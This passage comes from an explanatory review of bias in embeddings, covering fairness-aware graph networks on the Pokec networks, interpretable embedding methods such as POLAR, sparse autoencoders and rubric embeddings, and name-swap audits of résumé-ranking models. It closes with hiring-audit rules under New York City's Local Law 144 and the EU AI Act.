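| Qian and colleagues, Pokec-z | 4.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Qian and colleagues, Pokec-n | 7.8 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
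| 2024 benchmark, Pokec-z | 10.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 2024 benchmark, Pokec-n | 14.7 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| Sasaki, smaller Pokec-z | 7.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| Sasaki, smaller Pokec-n | 7.9 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| Sasaki, larger Pokec-z | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Sasaki, larger Pokec-n | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

FairGNN reduced the gap in six of the eight comparisons, and its loss of accuracy ranged from zero to about 4 points. This is reasonable evidence that it makes a GNN fairer, at least on this social network. NIFTY showed an improvement in two of the three benchmarks. The size of any improvement is very uncertain, because the ordinary GNN's gap on Pokec-z was more than twice as large in the 2024 benchmark as in Qian and colleagues' benchmark.

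On the Pokec-z and Pokec-n networks, FairGNN mostly undoes the harm that came from using the links, but it also loses most of the accuracy that the links had added. On Pokec-z, the plain network of Qian and colleagues had a parity gap of 2.8 points and an accuracy of 65.2%, while FairGNN had a gap of 2.4 points and an accuracy of 66.0%. On Pokec-n, FairGNN's gap was 0.8 points smaller than the plain network's, and its accuracy was 1.7 points lower.

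## Interpretable embeddings as a way to find bias, 2020–2026

The individual numbers in an ordinary embedding don't stand for things a person could name, such as gender or years of experience, which makes it harder to find which part of the vectors is responsible for a fairness gap. Researchers have tried to make vectors readable by rating words on scales between opposites, by training a second network to find features that people can name, and by replacing the embedding with criteria chosen by experts.

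### Why a single dimension has no meaning

Word2vec training depends only on the dot products between vectors, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together. In an invented two-dimensional example, "nurse" is (0.8, 0.6) and "she" is (1, 0), so their dot product is 0.8. After a 45-degree rotation, "nurse" is (0.14, 0.99) and "she" is (0.71, 0.71), and the dot product is still 0.8. Both versions fit the text equally well, so nothing in the training favours the one whose first dimension lines up with "she". An auditor who compares the seventeenth number in every occupation's vector will therefore probably see a mixture of gender, topic and much else.

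The gender direction defined by Bolukbasi and colleagues avoids this problem because it is a single interpretable axis in the embedding space, but it shows only associations with gender.

### Scales between opposites

*The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) uses word vectors to rate words on 1,468 scales, each a line between the vectors of two antonyms. It adapts the semantic differential, a method that Charles Osgood and colleagues described in 1957, in which people rate a concept such as "love" on seven-step scales between opposites such as "rivalry" and "friendship".

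Each scale i has a direction a_i, the vector of one opposite minus the vector of the other. A word's ratings e₁, e₂ and so on are the amounts of these directions that add up to the word's vector w:

e₁a₁ + e₂a₂ + … + e_N a_N = w

If A is the matrix with the directions as its rows, this is a change of basis:

Aᵀe = w, and therefore e = (Aᵀ)⁺ w

The sign ⁺ stands for the Moore–Penrose inverse, which also exists for matrices that are not square.

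Suppose the direction from "woman" to "man" is (1, 0), the direction from "gentle" to "rough" is (0.6, 0.8), and "nurse" is (−0.96, −0.28). On the gender scale alone, "nurse" rates −0.96, well towards "woman". With both scales, the ratings are −0.75 for gender and −0.35 for roughness, because −0.75 × (1, 0) − 0.35 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.96, −0.28). The two scales overlap, so the roughness scale now accounts for part of the original gender rating. A word's gender rating therefore depends on which other scales are used, and an auditor who compares two embeddings has to use the same scales for both.

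With 1,468 scales and vectors of 300 numbers, infinitely many sets of ratings add up to the same vector. The Moore–Penrose inverse gives the set with the smallest sum of squares. When the number of scales is close to 300, the calculation becomes unstable and the ratings are unreliable.

On eight tests, such as classifying news articles and questions, the new vectors' accuracy differed from that of the old ones by less than 5%. To find out whether the ratings make sense to people, Mathew and colleagues showed three annotators 100 words, each with the five scales on which POLAR gave it the most extreme ratings and five scales from the bottom half. The scale that the annotators found most relevant was among POLAR's five in 88% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The annotators' top five scales all matched POLAR's in only 9% of cases, but the annotators also agreed with each other on only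 two or three scales per word.

There is much less evidence on bias. POLAR gives "nurse" a rating of −3.834 on the scale between "man" and "woman", on the "woman" side. Mathew and colleagues call this a preliminary result, and it is hard to interpret without ratings for other occupations. They also note that POLAR keeps any bias in the original vectors. This helps an audit, but the auditor can see the bias only on the scales in the list. Race is particularly hard to audit this way because the scales are built from antonyms, and ethnic groups have none.

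### Scales for each sense of a word

"Black" and "white" can refer to race or colour, so a scale between their word2vec vectors mixes the two senses. Engler, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *SensePOLAR*, separate the senses using BERT, in which a word's vector changes with the sentence. They took 1,763 pairs of opposite senses from WordNet, a dictionary database with example sentences. The vector for each sense is the average of the word's vectors in its example sentences, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in POLAR. "Coal" and "snow" get neutral ratings on the resulting ethnicity scale but lie far apart on the colour scale.

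Engler and colleagues report that "physics" rates highly towards "male". They also looked for the scales on which two related vectors differ most. When BERT estimated how likely one sentence was to follow another, it rated a sentence calling a group criminals as more likely for "Hispanic people" than for "American people". The scales that best separated "Hispanic" from "American" mostly concerned legal status, with "Hispanic" on the side of "undocumented" and "irregular". In another test, BERT filled in the missing job in a sentence about a man who "works as a" something because he is black. Changing "black" to "white" changed the predicted jobs, and the vectors for the blank differed most on the scale between "employed" and "unemployed", with the vector from the "black" sentence on the side of "unemployed".

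These are single examples, and with 1,763 scales some will always show a large difference. Replacing "Hispanic" with several other nationalities would show whether the scales for legal status still stand out.

A rating also may not reflect what anyone believes. BERT's vector for "doctor" lies far towards "guilty" on the scale from "innocent" to "guilty". Engler and colleagues suspect this is because guilty doctors make better stories than innocent ones. An auditor who finds an extreme rating therefore has to look at the training texts that produced it.

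### Features learned from data

POLAR works only if somebody names the scales in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features from data, and labels come afterwards. Language models seem to represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, so each dimension takes part in several features at once, which researchers call superposition. An SAE rewrites such a vector x as a longer list a, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

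a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b so that x̂ is close to x while few entries of a are active. The function σ sets weak signals to zero. Since only a few entries can be active at a time, each tends to represent something recognisable, such as mentions of dogs.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, turn whole texts into readable vectors this way:

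1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads the text. The program takes the vector of each token (a word or part of a word) from the model's 50th layer.
2. An SAE made by the company Goodfire converts each of these vectors into 65,536 activations, one for each feature.
3. For each feature, the program keeps the highest activation among all the tokens. If a feature for insults has activations of 0, 0, 3.1 and 0.4 on the four tokens of a comment, the comment's value for insults is 3.1.
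4. Each feature gets a label from a language model that has compared ten phrases in which the feature is active with ten in which it isn't.

Taking the highest activation across a text lets one word determine its score, so a single "she" in a long CV would count as much as twenty. In an average, it might almost disappear.

### Features that occur together

To look for bias in a collection of texts, Jiang and colleagues note which features are present in each text and search for pairs that occur together more often than expected. They measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information, which divides PMI by its highest possible value for pairs that are equally frequent:

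NPMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) ] / (−log P(i, j))

An NPMI of 0 means the two features are independent, and 1 means they always occur together. Most of the strongest pairs are trivial, such as "dog" and "pet", so the program also compares the two labels with an ordinary text embedding model and keeps only pairs with dissimilar labels. In one setting, a pair needed an NPMI above 0.6 and a label similarity below 0.2.

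In a sample of 5,000 internet comments from the CivilComments dataset, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. A language model that checked the comments confirmed most of these links. Another language model, given the comments and told to look for unexpected correlations, did not find similar ones.

The SAE method also did better in a test with planted patterns. The team hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations, while the language model's success depended on the order of the texts. In a larger test, where the Croatian texts made up 0.5% of the collection, the language model found them in only two of ten batches.

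The finding about offensive language concerns the comments, not any company's embedding model, since Llama was only used to analyze them. The co-occurrence also doesn't show who is offending whom, because a comment that quotes an insult to condemn it can activate the same features. But a program trained on such comments to detect abuse might treat any mention of a religion as a sign of abuse. Jiang and colleagues found that a model called Tulu-3 had picked up a correlation of this kind. In its training data, answers to mathematical questions often contained "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 learned to add the phrase, even when answering some programming questions, while a related Llama model never did.

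### What the search can miss

The threshold favours rare features. The invented figures below are for 5,000 comments, 100 of which are offensive.

| | Small religious group | Large religious group |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that mention the group | 50 | 500 |
| Offensive comments that mention it | 40 | 60 |
| Number expected by chance | 1 | 10 |
| NPMI | 0.76 | 0.41 |

The large group appears in 60% of the offensive comments, six times as often as expected, but the pair scores below 0.6. An auditor who already knows which groups matter should look up their features directly instead of relying on the list of strongest pairs.

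Comparing labels could also hide bias. If the text embedding model itself associates a group with offensive language, the two labels will look similar, and the program will discard the pair as obvious.

Missing labels are another problem. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features, leaving 6% unlabeled. They suggest that Goodfire may have caused this by removing many harmful features. If so, the labels an auditor most needs are likely to be missing, since the removed features could plausibly include those for slurs or demeaning stereotypes. Some harmful features remained, such as those for offensive language in the comments, but an audit may find no bias only because the relevant feature is missing.

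Jiang and colleagues also mention feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive in some cases because a more specific one activates instead. A feature labelled "women" might then miss certain women's names. The features an SAE can find also depend on its training texts, which in this case were a million conversations with chatbots.

### A model trained on 37 novels

Nobody can read all the text a large language model was trained on, so it is hard to check whether the model's features reflect that text. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontë sisters. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each of the model's eight layers.

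To label the features, they wrote 665 short prompts and marked which of 11 concepts each one contained, such as male, female, marriage, wealth and duty. "His wife", for example, counts as marriage, female and male. For each feature and concept they calculated

ΔP = P(active | concept present) − P(active | concept absent)

They kept features with a positive ΔP and ranked them by average precision, which is 1 if a feature is always more active on prompts with the concept than on the others. Of the 29,568 features in the eight SAEs, 523 were selective enough to use.

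Six of the seven most precise features were for "male". The best had an average precision of 0.74 and no link to a second concept. More features had "female" as their main concept (121, compared with 74 for "male"), but most of these were also active for family, marriage or another concept, which made "female" the hub of the network. Marriage had strong links to wealth and society but only a weak link to love, which fits the novels.

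Mahran and Simbeck speculate that the difference between "male" and "female" comes from the novels' narration, which takes a woman's perspective and describes men from outside. The prompts could also have produced the difference. If the prompts about women mention marriage and family more often than the prompts about men, "female" will look like a hub regardless of the model's training data. Running the same prompts through a model trained on other books would help separate the two explanations. Mahran and Simbeck acknowledge that their results depend on the prompts and the choice of concepts.

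### Readable dimensions for networks

In a network there are no words to put on a scale, but a dimension can stand for a community. Piaggesi, Khosla and colleagues (2023), in *DINE*, start with finished node embeddings, such as those from DeepWalk, and train an autoencoder to rewrite them with numbers between 0 and 1. A penalty discourages dimensions from covering the same parts of the network. The meaning of a dimension is then the set of links that it helps to predict. With K dimensions, dimension d adds approximately

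u_d · v_d / K

to the score for a link between nodes u and v.

Piaggesi and colleagues compared each dimension's links with the communities that a standard algorithm found in the network. On five networks, the average F1 score for the best match was 0.42 to 0.50 for DeepWalk and 0.59 to 0.66 after the rewriting, with little loss in link prediction. In *Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning*, Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla (2024) train readable node embeddings from the start instead of rewriting finished ones.

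No published fairness audit appears to have used either method. The closest work may be a study by Gogoglou and colleagues, which *Interpreting Node Embedding Distances Through n-order Proximity Neighbourhoods* (2024) cites. They examined how individual dimensions correspond to labels from outside the network, which could include gender or race.

An audit would be simple to set up. Suppose two members of a social network have the vectors (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.3, 0.5). Multiplying them dimension by dimension gives 0.72, 0.03 and 0.10, so the first dimension accounts for 85% of the score for a link between them. If that dimension represents a community that is almost entirely female, the auditor can trace the recommendation mostly to that community. But the community might have formed around a shared profession, and the auditor can't tell from the dimension alone whether gender or work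 brought its members together.

### Criteria chosen by experts

All these methods make an existing embedding easier to read, but *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) does not use one. It addresses label bias, which arises when a program learns from past human ratings that favoured one group.

They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as correct and added bias by raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same amount, with b between 0 and 2.5. They then trained a program to predict the biased scores from text embeddings of the CVs, essays, letters and transcripts.

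Although the data had no gender column, a classifier could tell women's files from men's with an AUC of 99.6%. To measure how this affected the predictions, Isley and colleagues had language models write a male and a female version of every file, changing names, pronouns, titles and references to groups such as fraternities. The program's bias is the average difference between its predictions for the two versions, and a positive value means it favours men.

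The bias follows from how well the embeddings reveal gender. If the program considers an applicant to be a man with probability π, its best estimate of the points added to the score is

πb − (1 − π)b = 2bπ − b

Switching from the female to the male version of a file raised π by 0.912 on average, and so raises this estimate by 2b × 0.912. The total is

bias = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912

where −0.67 is the bias that remains when b is zero.

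| b | Bias of the program, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.67 |
| 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.15 |
| 2.5 | 3.89 |

For b = 1, the calculation is −0.67 + 1.824 = 1.15 points. The formula assumes that the added bias depends only on gender, and the measured values matched it almost perfectly. If the programme had admitted the top fifth of applicants by predicted score, both the share of women and the average true score of those admitted would have dropped at b = 2.5, with the share of women falling to almost zero.

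In the first row of the table, the program favours women by 0.67 points even though it learned from the original scores. Isley and colleagues think the embeddings leave out something relevant to admission that is more common among women, so the program uses gender as a stand-in for it. When they added more information about the applicants' records, this bias almost disappeared. They suggest the same thing may have happened with an Amazon hiring program that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", a result people usually blame on biased past decisions.

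In the second row, where b = 0.37, the scores put women at a disadvantage of about 0.7 points, but changing the names and pronouns would not affect the average prediction, because two errors cancel out. An auditor who finds no effect in such a test therefore can't conclude that the ratings behind a program were fair.

### Deleting or averaging out gender

One remedy is to delete the signs of gender before computing the embeddings. Isley and colleagues replaced names with placeholders and "he" or "she" with "they", but a classifier could still predict gender with an AUC of 81.2%. Others have found much the same with recruitment data. Deleting these signs makes the male and female versions of a file identical, so the program passes the swap test automatically, but it can still learn the label bias from the remaining clues.

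Another remedy, averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each file, also guarantees a swap bias of zero. But it removes the 0.67 points that had made up for missing information about women, and the program then admitted substantially fewer women than a program based on experts' criteria.

Isley and colleagues reject erasure methods with a mathematical argument. If a vector R is fully independent of gender G, then so is any decision d(R) that depends only on the vector, and therefore

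P(G = g | d(R) = 1) = P(G = g)

The admitted group must have the same share of women as the applicants, so both genders have the same admission rate.

Suppose 600 women and 400 men apply, and 30% of the women and 20% of the men are qualified. A perfect program would admit 180 women and 80 men. If a program uses vectors that are fully independent of gender and admits the same total of 260, it has to take 26% of each group, or 156 women and 104 men. At least 24 qualified women lose their places to unqualified men. Isley and colleagues add that balancing admissions this way might be illegal in the United States.

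The argument is sound for full independence but not decisive, because people who distrust the definition of "qualified" may want equal admission rates. Linear erasure also equalizes only the groups' average vectors, which doesn't guarantee equal rates. Isley and colleagues reply that even approximate independence can move the rates substantially closer together. They didn't test erasure in their experiments, however, so its downside in these data is unknown.

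### The 396 criteria

Isley and colleagues worked with the admissions staff to draw up 396 features that officers consider relevant. Of these, 335 describe academic records (such as grades in calculus), 39 concern the letters of recommendation, 14 the essays and 8 the applicants' work experience. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series then scored every file on each feature. Each file's list of scores is its "rubric embedding", and a person can understand what every number in it means.

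Programs trained on the rubric embeddings had almost no swap bias, however large b was. This is not surprising, since the criteria leave out gender and most do not depend on a name, but it does show that names and pronouns had little effect on the language models' scoring. But the swap test cannot detect indirect clues, such as a choice of courses that is more common among men.

The admissions results are better evidence, because the share of women among admitted students stayed stable even at high values of b. If the criteria had revealed gender well, the program would have used them to reproduce the bias, as it did with ordinary embeddings. Of all the methods in the experiment, the rubric also produced the groups of admitted students that were most balanced and best qualified, including by grades.

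Programs that used ordinary embeddings, alone or with the rubric, predicted the biased scores more accurately than programs that used only the rubric. The rubric-only programs predicted the original scores more accurately. The extra information in the embeddings mainly helped the programs learn the artificial bias. A company with only biased ratings to test against would therefore probably choose the worse program.

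Part of the rubric's success may be specific to this experiment. The "true" scores came from officers who used much the same criteria, so the rubric contains nearly everything that went into those scores. It might predict students' later performance less well. The criteria themselves can also be biased. If professors write less enthusiastic letters for women, a feature for recommendation strength will accurately record the difference, and changing the applicant's name in the letter won't reveal the bias.

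Isley and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Writing a good rubric takes much time and expertise. Biased ratings can still distort the weight of a legitimate criterion. If women do more public service, for example, a program that learns from ratings biased against women may give public service too little weight. A rubric that omits group membership is also unsuitable where membership matters, as it can in estimating medical risks or in affirmative action.

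## Audits of text embedding models in hiring, 2024–2026

A program that ranks applicants with a text embedding model sorts CVs by the cosine between each CV's vector and the job advertisement's vector. Recruiters mostly read the top of the list, so small differences in cosine can matter. Suppose a CV headed "Kristine Williams" has a cosine of 0.712, and its closest competitors have 0.715, 0.711, 0.710, 0.709 and 0.701. The CV ranks second. If changing the name to "Latrice Williams" lowers the cosine to 0.708, the CV ranks fifth, and a recruiter who reads only the top three doesn't see it.

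A name-swapping audit repeatedly changes the names on résumés and leaves everything else the same, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did when they tested employers. Because the qualifications stay the same, any change in rank comes from the name. This was not the case in the experiment in which ChatGPT scored résumés it had written itself.

### Three models and eighty names

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) audited three open models built on the language model Mistral-7B: E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. It used 554 CVs and 571 job advertisements from nine occupations, including chief executives, engineers and teachers. Each CV appeared under 80 first names, 20 each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black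 or a White American.

They first checked that the ranking worked. CVs from the advertised occupation had cosines 0.044 higher on average than other CVs. This check is necessary because a system that can't tell suitable applicants from unsuitable ones can look neutral for that reason alone. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) found this problem in AI platforms that screen résumés.

For each advertisement, Wilson and Caliskan selected the 10% of CVs with the highest cosine similarity to it. They then used a chi-square test to check whether one group appeared significantly more often than another among the selected CVs. With three models and nine occupations, they ran 27 tests per comparison.

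| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women and White men | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |

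The percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, a summary for the Brookings Institution (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), blurs this by stating that Black men's names were selected 0% of the time in comparison with White men's. A group can lose every test and still make up 40% of those selected. The 8.6% figure for race is also puzzling, because 8.6% of 27 tests is 2.3, which is not a whole number.

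The intersectional tests showed that Black men did worse than Black women, while White men and White women did about equally well. Tests of race or gender alone would have missed this. The rankings did not follow the demographic make-up of each occupation. For example, women's names did better for engineers in some tests, although only 15% of American engineers in that category are women. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat White and male as a default regardless of the job.

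### Common names and rare names

In these tests, Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. When they used White names that were about as frequent as the Black names, the result reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

Much of the apparent preference for White names is therefore an effect of frequency, like the one van Loon and colleagues found in tweets. The effect still harms applicants with rare names, who lose places, and it makes the result depend heavily on which names an auditor picks. The frequencies are also rough, because Mistral's training text is not public and the counts had to come from another collection. The count for "May" presumably includes the month.

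Name frequency cannot explain why Black men did worse than Black women, because their names were about equally common. However, the same 20 names represent each group on every CV, so a few names that happen to score badly could account for part of the difference.

A name also has more influence in a short document. When the CVs contained only a name and a job title, the share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85.2%. All of the increase was in tests that favoured women's names.

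### Nine models and their words for gender

*Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) compared models from nine organisations, including OpenAI, Cohere, Amazon and Google. For each of several dozen occupations, it measured whether a model associated the occupation more with "woman" or "man", and more with "girl" or "boy".

Most models associated nurses and homemakers with women, and captains and managers with men. However, BERT associated most occupations with men, while Llama 2 associated every one with women, construction workers particularly strongly. The results also depended on which gendered words were used. In Cohere's model, "lawyer" was closer to "man" than to "woman", but closer to "girl" than to "boy".

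If every occupation leans the same way, the cause is more likely to be the position of the word "woman" than a stereotype about jobs. In that case, the differences between occupations are more informative than the scores themselves. Score sizes are also hard to compare across models, because some models squeeze all their cosines into a narrow range, where a difference of 0.02 may be large. Scores ranged from about −0.02 to 0.02 in Voyage AI's model and from −0.2 to 0.5 in msmarco-distilbert. The scores also don't measure how many places an applicant would lose in a ranking.

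### Who drops off the shortlist

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, measured that loss in four commercial models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. Their measure is the share of shortlisted CVs that fall off the shortlist when the name changes:

exclusion = (CVs in the top n that rank below n after the change) / n

On 525 synthetic CVs, changing the gender or race implied by the name pushed an average of 45.75% of the top five CVs off the shortlist. Even with a shortlist of 100, every model excluded more than 12%. Averaged over shortlist sizes, the exclusion rate was almost the same for gender (31.78%) and race (31.66%).

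Seshadri and colleagues then made changes unrelated to gender or race. They swapped one name for another from the same group, introduced ten typos, or replaced line breaks with spaces. These changes could have effects comparable to those of changing race or gender. High exclusion is therefore evidence that a ranking is fragile, but not necessarily that it is biased. Exclusion also counts applicants who drop out without showing which group gains.

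A second measure, taken from Wilson and Caliskan, does show which groups a model favors. Among the top 10% of CVs, White women were the largest group in 48% of cases with Cohere's model, and Black men in 4%. With Mistral's model, White men were the largest group in 73% of cases, and White women in 5%. Two employers could therefore disadvantage different groups of applicants just by using models from different companies.

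The percentage of significant results depends strongly on sample size. Seshadri and colleagues found that 3.7% of results were significant when they tested each advertisement separately and 30.7% when they pooled the advertisements for each occupation, although the rankings had not changed. Wilson and Caliskan also pooled by occupation in their 27 tests, so their high percentages partly reflect large samples.

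### Languages with grammatical gender

In an English CV without a name, a few pronouns may be the only sign of gender, while in French the job title itself can change, from "développeur" to "développeuse". Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, tested eleven open models on synthetic freelancer profiles in five languages. They made 669 copies of profiles, changing only the gendered words, and ranked each version against the same competitors for 200 project descriptions.

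The table shows the share of cases in which both versions reached the top ten, out of those in which at least one did. A value of 1.00 means that gender made no difference to the top ten.

| Model | English | Dutch | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Arctic Embed v2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
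| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

With E5 (base), changing the gender of a French profile moved it by 525 places on average in a pool of 4,019, and the masculine version nearly always ranked higher. This may be because project descriptions use masculine titles, which match masculine profiles word for word.

Jouanneau and colleagues single out Arctic Embed v2 because it ranked profiles best and favoured neither gender consistently. But in Spanish, nearly half of the profiles that reached the top ten in one version missed it in the other. A ranking like this can be fair to women and men on average while treating individuals arbitrarily. An audit in English would not reveal this problem in Spanish.

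### Age and disability

In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested for bias beyond gender and race. The team, mostly from the staffing company ManpowerGroup, had language models write CVs without personal details, then add signs of age, disability, North African origin, languages spoken and distance from work. An embedding model ranked 100 candidates for each of five jobs. Of 90 checks, 86 passed and 4 were borderline.

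These results don't isolate the effect of age, because the signs came in nine fixed combinations and every version with an older applicant also changed at least one other characteristic. The version describing an older woman with a disability moved the most, by an average of 5.3 places out of 100.

The design could also miss a serious bias because the program ranked each version only against other candidates with the same combination of signs. If being older lowered every cosine by 0.1, the older candidates would stay in the same order and no measure based on rank would change. Only the comparison of raw scores could detect the penalty, and it allowed an average shift of 0.02, nearly half of what belonging to the right occupation added in Wilson and Caliskan's models. A language model also reduced each CV to a list of roles, skills and education before the embedding, which probably removed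 many of the signs.

### Does further training add bias?

Companies often train a general embedding model further for their own purposes. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) compared two ways of doing this. It measured bias by the average cosine similarity between women's and men's biographies within each of 28 professions, with a lower average counting as more bias. The original E5 model scored 0.776. Training it to separate relevant from irrelevant pairs of texts left the score almost unchanged at 0.764, while distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's output, lowered it to 0.599.

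Distillation may have moved all biographies further apart, including those of two women. Yadav found that the difference was unstable and sometimes reversed after adjustments for the overall shape of the vector space. In a second test, on stereotyped sentences, distillation strengthened the stereotypes about professions and gender, but the original model's significant racial bias disappeared. The test for religion had only 79 examples and showed no significant bias in any model.

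Yadav's correction of an earlier analysis is useful for any such audit. The earlier analysis treated hundreds of millions of pairs of biographies as independent observations, although the pairs came from a few thousand people. As a result, it found a difference of 0.0046 overwhelmingly significant.

*ConFit v2* (2025), which introduced a model for matching CVs to jobs, provides some evidence on actual rankings. Including gender in the training CVs widened the gender gap in the rankings by about 10%, or by about 6% when the training also used difficult examples of unsuitable matches.

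### Removing gender before the ranking

An employer might instead delete the signs of gender, or train a scoring program to ignore them. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys compared the two methods on FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic profiles with short biographies, and found deletion fairer. A classifier given the original biographies and a few scores for skills and experience identified gender with 96.9% to 99.5% accuracy, depending on the embedding. Even averaged fastText word vectors gave 98.5%. With names, pronouns and titles deleted, accuracy ranged from 74.5% for fastText to 80.2% for OpenAI's larger model, so the most capable embedding may also be the best at picking up indirect clues.

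The scoring program learned from scores biased against women. The published percentages imply that the 100 best candidates in the test data, by FairCVdb's unbiased scores, were 49 men and 51 women. The table shows how many of these 100 candidates each program placed in its own top 100. "Adversarial" means training with gradient reversal.

| Embedding | Original text | Original text, adversarial | Gender words deleted | Gender words deleted, adversarial |
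|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 44 men, 18 women | 44 men, 35 women | 39 men, 34 women | 43 men, 32 women |
| MPNet | 45 men, 19 women | 44 men, 33 women | 40 men, 34 women | 43 men, 38 women |
| OpenAI, small | 46 men, 21 women | 47 men, 31 women | 38 men, 35 women | 45 men, 34 women |
| OpenAI, large | 47 men, 24 women | 47 men, 29 women | 42 men, 36 women | 41 men, 37 women |

Deletion has an advantage in fairness partly because it finds fewer of the best men. Averaged over the two genders, adversarial training on the original text found a larger share of the best candidates than deletion did with six of the nine embeddings. Adding adversarial training after deletion raised that share with eight of the nine, but did not consistently narrow the gender gap.

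Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys did not fix the balance between accuracy and fairness in advance. For each of several weights α, they looked for the settings with the lowest value of

prediction error + α × difference between the score distributions of women and men

They discarded any version that had both a higher error and a larger difference between women and men than another version. Of the remaining versions with an error at most 30% above that of the version chosen with α = 0, they took the one with the smallest difference. Suppose three versions have errors of 0.040, 0.048 and 0.055, and differences of 0.25, 0.12 and 0.05. If the first is the version chosen with α = 0, the limit is 0.052, so they would take the second. After gender words were deleted, the limit was 10%.

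This procedure measures error against the biased scores, because a real employer would have no others. A program with a higher error can therefore be better. The 30% limit and the aim of similar scores for women and men are both matters of judgement. That aim suits FairCVdb, where the best candidates are almost evenly divided between women and men, but real applicants for a particular job may not be.

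Synthetic data can't show how well these methods would work on real applications. Real CVs are messier and contain more indirect signs of gender, such as career breaks. Recruiters' bias may depend on those signs as well as on gender itself. No one has unbiased scores for real applications to compare the results with.

### What the law asks an employer to calculate

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias. Under the city's rules, an independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

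impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In this hypothetical example, a tool selects from 400 applicants.

| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 30 of 100 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 30 of 100 | 30% | 1.00 |
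| White women | 24 of 100 | 24% | 24 / 30 = 0.80 |
| Black men | 18 of 100 | 18% | 18 / 30 = 0.60 |

The rates by sex alone are 24% for men and 27% for women, a ratio of 0.89. The rates by race alone are also 24% and 27%. Black men's low rate is visible only when sex and race are combined. The four-fifths rule in federal guidelines from 1978 treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require ratios for age or disability.

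Hiring tools that use embeddings often give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these tools, New York City's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This measure can hide a difference among the highest-scoring applicants. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread and means 0.2 standard deviations apart. Then 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85, but the ratio is only 0.59 for scores in the top 1% of all applicants.

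In their Brookings article, Wilson and Caliskan criticise the law for exempting firms that use AI alongside human decision-makers and for letting firms decide for themselves whether they qualify.

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Their providers must examine the training and test data for possible bias, and employers must assign people to oversee the systems. The Act does not prescribe a particular measure of bias, such as an impact ratio. As adopted in 2024, it set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so whether employers must comply in December 2026 depends on that amendment.

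Neither law requires a test of the embedding itself. Local Law 144 covers the results of the whole tool, and the AI Act leaves the choice of tests open. An impact ratio compares groups made up of different people, so it can be low because their qualifications differ. It can also be 1.00 when a tool penalises one group's names, if that group is better qualified. Swapping the names on applications would detect the penalty, but Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to do this.
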